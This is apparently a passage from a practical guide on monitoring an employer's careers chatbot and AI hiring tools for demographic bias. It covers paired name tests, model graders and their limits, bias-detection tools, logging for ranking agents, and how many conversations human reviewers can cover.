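(|90 − 50| − 1)² ÷ (90 + 50) = 10.9

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the chatbot is probably steering people. If applicants took its advice, group B's average chance of an interview would be 1.6 percentage points lower than group A's (4% × 40).

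Standard fairness toolkits offer little help with monitoring the outputs of language models. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that these toolkits assume labelled decisions about a real population and do not generate or analyse paired test cases. The paper therefore presents a system that writes résumés and changes one characteristic at a time.

### The ChatGPT name study

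The best-known paired test is still the one OpenAI published in October 2024. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT, mostly in late 2023, and had six models answer them for users with different names. They sorted requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a résumé, which covered about 30% of the traffic they classified. A language model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

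One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering purely by chance. Another quarter will do the opposite. The study therefore reports a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

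Here the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, it would be 36% − 16% = 20%. In the real case, changing "5" projects to "some" projects made the gap between the names disappear, which shows that a finding from one prompt can depend on a small change in wording.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the newer models. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. Across four models, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's stored memories as when it came from the user's written profile.

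Detecting rates this low takes a large sample. If reversed stereotypes are a tenth as common as ordinary ones, as in this study, an 80% chance of detecting a net rate of 0.1% requires about 9,500 pairs, while a rate of 2% requires fewer than 500. Testing a few risky tasks separately is therefore much more efficient than sampling everything, for the same reason that a hiring audit should examine each position.

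### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI turned the study into a regular test. Its system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes over 600 conversations in which the user gives a name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. The researchers chose requests that had produced especially biased answers from GPT-4o mini. They estimate that these requests are ten times harder than normal traffic, so they divide the score by ten. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 about 0.0100, GPT-5.4 0.0088 and GPT-5.5 0.0112, where lower is better. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with its predecessors. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 in July.

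A fixed test makes versions comparable, but this one covers only male and female names. A model with new stereotypes could also pass, because the requests target an old model's weaknesses. The division by ten makes the absolute level of the score doubtful. Read as a share of answers, 0.0112 is 1.1%, more than ten times the 2024 ceiling for random chats. The two tests differ too much to conclude that ChatGPT has become more biased, so the score is best used to compare models. OpenAI reports it at each release, using a fixed set of requests, so it is closer to a repeated audit than to monitoring of live use.

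### Results that depend on the model and the marker

Paired tests are also common for models that screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white applicants.

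None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by up to 3 points, even after a correction for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, although only one model represents the older generation. They used one set of instructions and suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a real screening product might behave differently. But the result is a good reason to rerun a paired test whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

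*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several studies that found bias in other directions, including one in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names and another in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different markers to represent a group. The same paper describes *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), in which Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts. They found that different markers for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and that the choice of marker could change both the size and direction of the measured bias.

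*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of marker and found that the most explicit ones produced more bias than subtler ones. Tests with prompts that include "I am a woman" may therefore overstate the bias affecting users who never mention their gender. Tests that use only names can understate bias, because models also react to dialect.

In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to the model's memory significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models handled questions about emotions, usually for the worse, and the effect differed between demographic groups. The employer should test its chatbot with the same information it receives in use, and with more than one marker for each group.

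### Using a second model as the grader

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so operators often use a second language model as a grader. They write a definition of the fault, give the grader a request with one answer or a pair of answers, and compare a sample of its labels with human judgements. Operators can also use a grader on live conversations, which they cannot do with a paired test.

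Graders can make surprising mistakes. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They got better results by hiding the groups and asking which answer people would stereotypically give to whom. They also ran every comparison twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, because order also affects graders' judgments.

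They then compared graders with the average ratings of workers recruited online. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship:

| Grader | Gender | Asian–white | Black–white | Hispanic–white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

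GPT-4o was a good substitute for human graders on gender but a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. The study concludes that graders from other companies do not agree with people substantially better. Most of the table supports this, but Llama's correlation with human graders for Hispanic users was twice GPT-4o's. Chance may explain some of this difference if the other comparisons were about as small as the one for gender, which used only 50 pairs of answers. Operators should still check a grader separately for each group they monitor.

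Reported agreement between graders and people varies widely with the task. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two graders matched the majority view of four people on 69% to 86% of labels, depending on which question about a story's characters was asked. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports 98.8% agreement on 720 answers, but the labels were simpler and the only human annotator was an author who knew the hypotheses.

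When bias is rare, a grader can agree with human reviewers on almost every answer and still miss all the biased ones. If one answer in 1,000 is biased, a grader that never flags anything will agree 99.9% of the time with a human who labels every answer correctly. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and would be zero for that grader.

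Operators can also check a grader by repeating the grading. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran 200 answers through the same grader twice, with randomness set to zero, and 12 of the stereotype labels changed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that graders' scores broadly followed people's, but people saw more bias than the graders did in answers the graders scored as nearly harmless. An operator that reviews only answers with high bias scores would miss some of that bias.

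A grader can have its own social bias. *BiasScope* (2026) lists among graders' known faults a tendency to score answers higher when they fit gender stereotypes. If the grader shares the chatbot's assumption that a man would prefer engineering, it may not flag it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that graders tend by default to judge like white, college-educated annotators. Telling them to judge as a member of another group is an unreliable remedy, because it moved their judgements closer to those of some groups but further from those of others, especially minorities.

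Grading live answers one by one also measures something different from a paired test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias, under its own definition, which it developed mainly for English and American politics. That figure measures slant in the answers but does not compare how the chatbot treats different users.

### Measuring and flagging wording

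Smaller models called classifiers can sort text into categories such as toxic or harmless, usually more cheaply than a large grader can. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, present a free package from the American company CVS Health that combines several such measurements. The user supplies prompts from the intended use, and the package collects answers, 25 per prompt in the example in its companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024). It then scores them in three ways:

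- Toxicity measures look for abusive language.
- Stereotype measures include how unevenly certain words appear near words for men and women.
- Counterfactual measures compare answers to prompts that differ only in a group marker, for example in how positive they sound.

LangFair becomes a monitoring tool only if the employer keeps running it on current requests and the current model. Even then, it could miss the steering towards role Y, because "You would be excellent in role X" and "You would be excellent in role Y" are equally polite and positive. The employer would have to add a measure of which role the chatbot recommends. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) offers a similar collection of measures, together with methods for reducing bias.

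On 30 June, the Vector Institute (2026) in Toronto released UnBias-Plus, a tool that works on text alone. Its specially trained language model marks phrases, names the type of bias, rates its severity, explains the problem and suggests a replacement. The institute's *FAQ* lists loaded language, sweeping generalisations and dehumanising framing among the categories. The institute proposes the tool for newsrooms, personnel departments and health records, and for checking a model's outputs before they reach users.

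*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady et al., 2026) tested a smaller and a larger version of its model on 350 samples of news text, half of them biased. The smaller version found 85% of the biased words and the larger one 71%, but the smaller one also wrongly flagged unbiased text more often. On the Vector Institute's public leaderboard, six of ten versions label unbiased articles as biased more than half the time. An employer that used one of those six to monitor a mostly neutral chatbot would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

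The quality scores came from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with people less well than GPT-4o did when Eloundou and colleagues tested both as graders. UnBias-Plus was also trained mainly on English-language news, so careers advice is outside its main subject area. Radwan and colleagues describe it as an assistant for human review rather than a final authority. The licence in their paper covers academic bodies and the institute's sponsors and partners, so an ordinary employer would need to check the terms despite the "open-source" label.

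Commercial observability products can attach graders or classifiers of this kind to the prompts and answers they record. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market of monitoring tools, both proprietary and free. Before buying one, an employer should ask whether the tool calculates its "bias" score by rating each text separately or by comparing answers across groups. Only a comparison can reveal a disparity, and it requires either paired requests or some record of who the users are.

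### A biased sentence and a disadvantaged person

A detector that flags wording and a monitor that measures disparities can disagree. The Vector Institute's demonstration changes "bossy" to "authoritative" in the sentence "The committee described the applicant as bossy". If the committee did say "bossy", the original sentence is an accurate report and possibly evidence of discrimination. The rewrite makes the record read better, but it does not change the applicant's chances, and it would make it harder for a lawyer to show what happened.

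The reverse case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector* (McLauchlan, 2026) mentions a London School of Economics study that found that AI tools used by British councils played down women's health problems compared with men's. A summary can leave out a woman's difficulty with walking without containing any loaded words. A reader would notice the omission only by comparing the summary with the original notes or with the summary of a man's otherwise identical case.

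Reviewers of a flagged phrase should also check whether the wording changed what someone received and whether the same thing happens more often to one group. An insult may deserve correction even if neither is true.

### What to log when a model ranks people or acts

If the employer lets a language model rank the 2,000 applicants, selection rates become useful again, because some people reach an interview and others do not. But a ranking has no pass mark. Whom it effectively rejects depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads, so the log has to include that. Beyond the general records any monitor needs, it should also contain:

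- the full instructions and the randomness setting;
- any stored memories or outside documents that the model used for each applicant;
- the order in which it received the applicants, since order can affect its judgement;
- any summary that the recruiter read.

A model's summaries matter because they can influence decisions that the model does not make. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests for this with résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Deleting names would not remove the risk, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés.

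An agent, a model that takes actions such as searching and sending messages, makes many small selections before anyone applies. Suppose it looks for candidates in a database:

| | Group A | Group B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles that match the search | 1,600 | 400 | – |
| Profiles opened | 320 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 0.50 |
| People messaged, of those opened | 96 (30%) | 12 (30%) | 1.00 |

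To see the disparity, the employer must record the full list of search results the agent chose from, because a log of only opened profiles and messages would show equal treatment. The same applies to any step where the agent narrows a list, including lists it makes for itself. These records may end up in court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminate.

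### What people can review

Suppose the careers chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month. A full-time reviewer who spends three minutes on each can read about 3,200 of them. Reading them one at a time would not reveal that the chatbot steers group B towards role Y, just as a recruiter reading single rejections cannot see a low selection ratio.

A grader can narrow the search for plainly offensive or stereotyped answers. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain such an answer, and the grader catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the reviewer gets 1,079 flags, of which only about 7% are correct. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 54 hours.

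The reviewer also needs to read some conversations the grader passed, because the flagged ones don't include the problems it missed. Reading 300 at random takes 15 hours. This check can reveal a bad grader, but it can't prove that a grader is good, because even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the grader could still have missed problems in as many as 1% of the conversations it passed, or about 1,000.

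In another 20 hours, a reviewer could judge 200 pairs from the paired test at six minutes each. The employer should hide the names and shuffle the order so that the reviewer cannot guess which answer is supposed to be worse. These judgements show whether people consider the differences that the grader counts to be harmful.

Privacy also limits this work, because applicants may tell a chatbot about an illness or a pregnancy. Eloundou and colleagues used a model as grader partly so that people would see fewer private chats, and they showed human raters only chats from public collections. An employer can similarly give reviewers paired test answers and remove personal details from any real conversations.

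Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. For paired tests, software can sensibly produce and count the answers, while people decide what counts as harm, check the grader and decide how to act on the results. An overseer who learned of the 4-point gap could have the chatbot list every open role instead of recommending one, then rerun the 1,000 pairs the same day rather than wait for another month of applicants.
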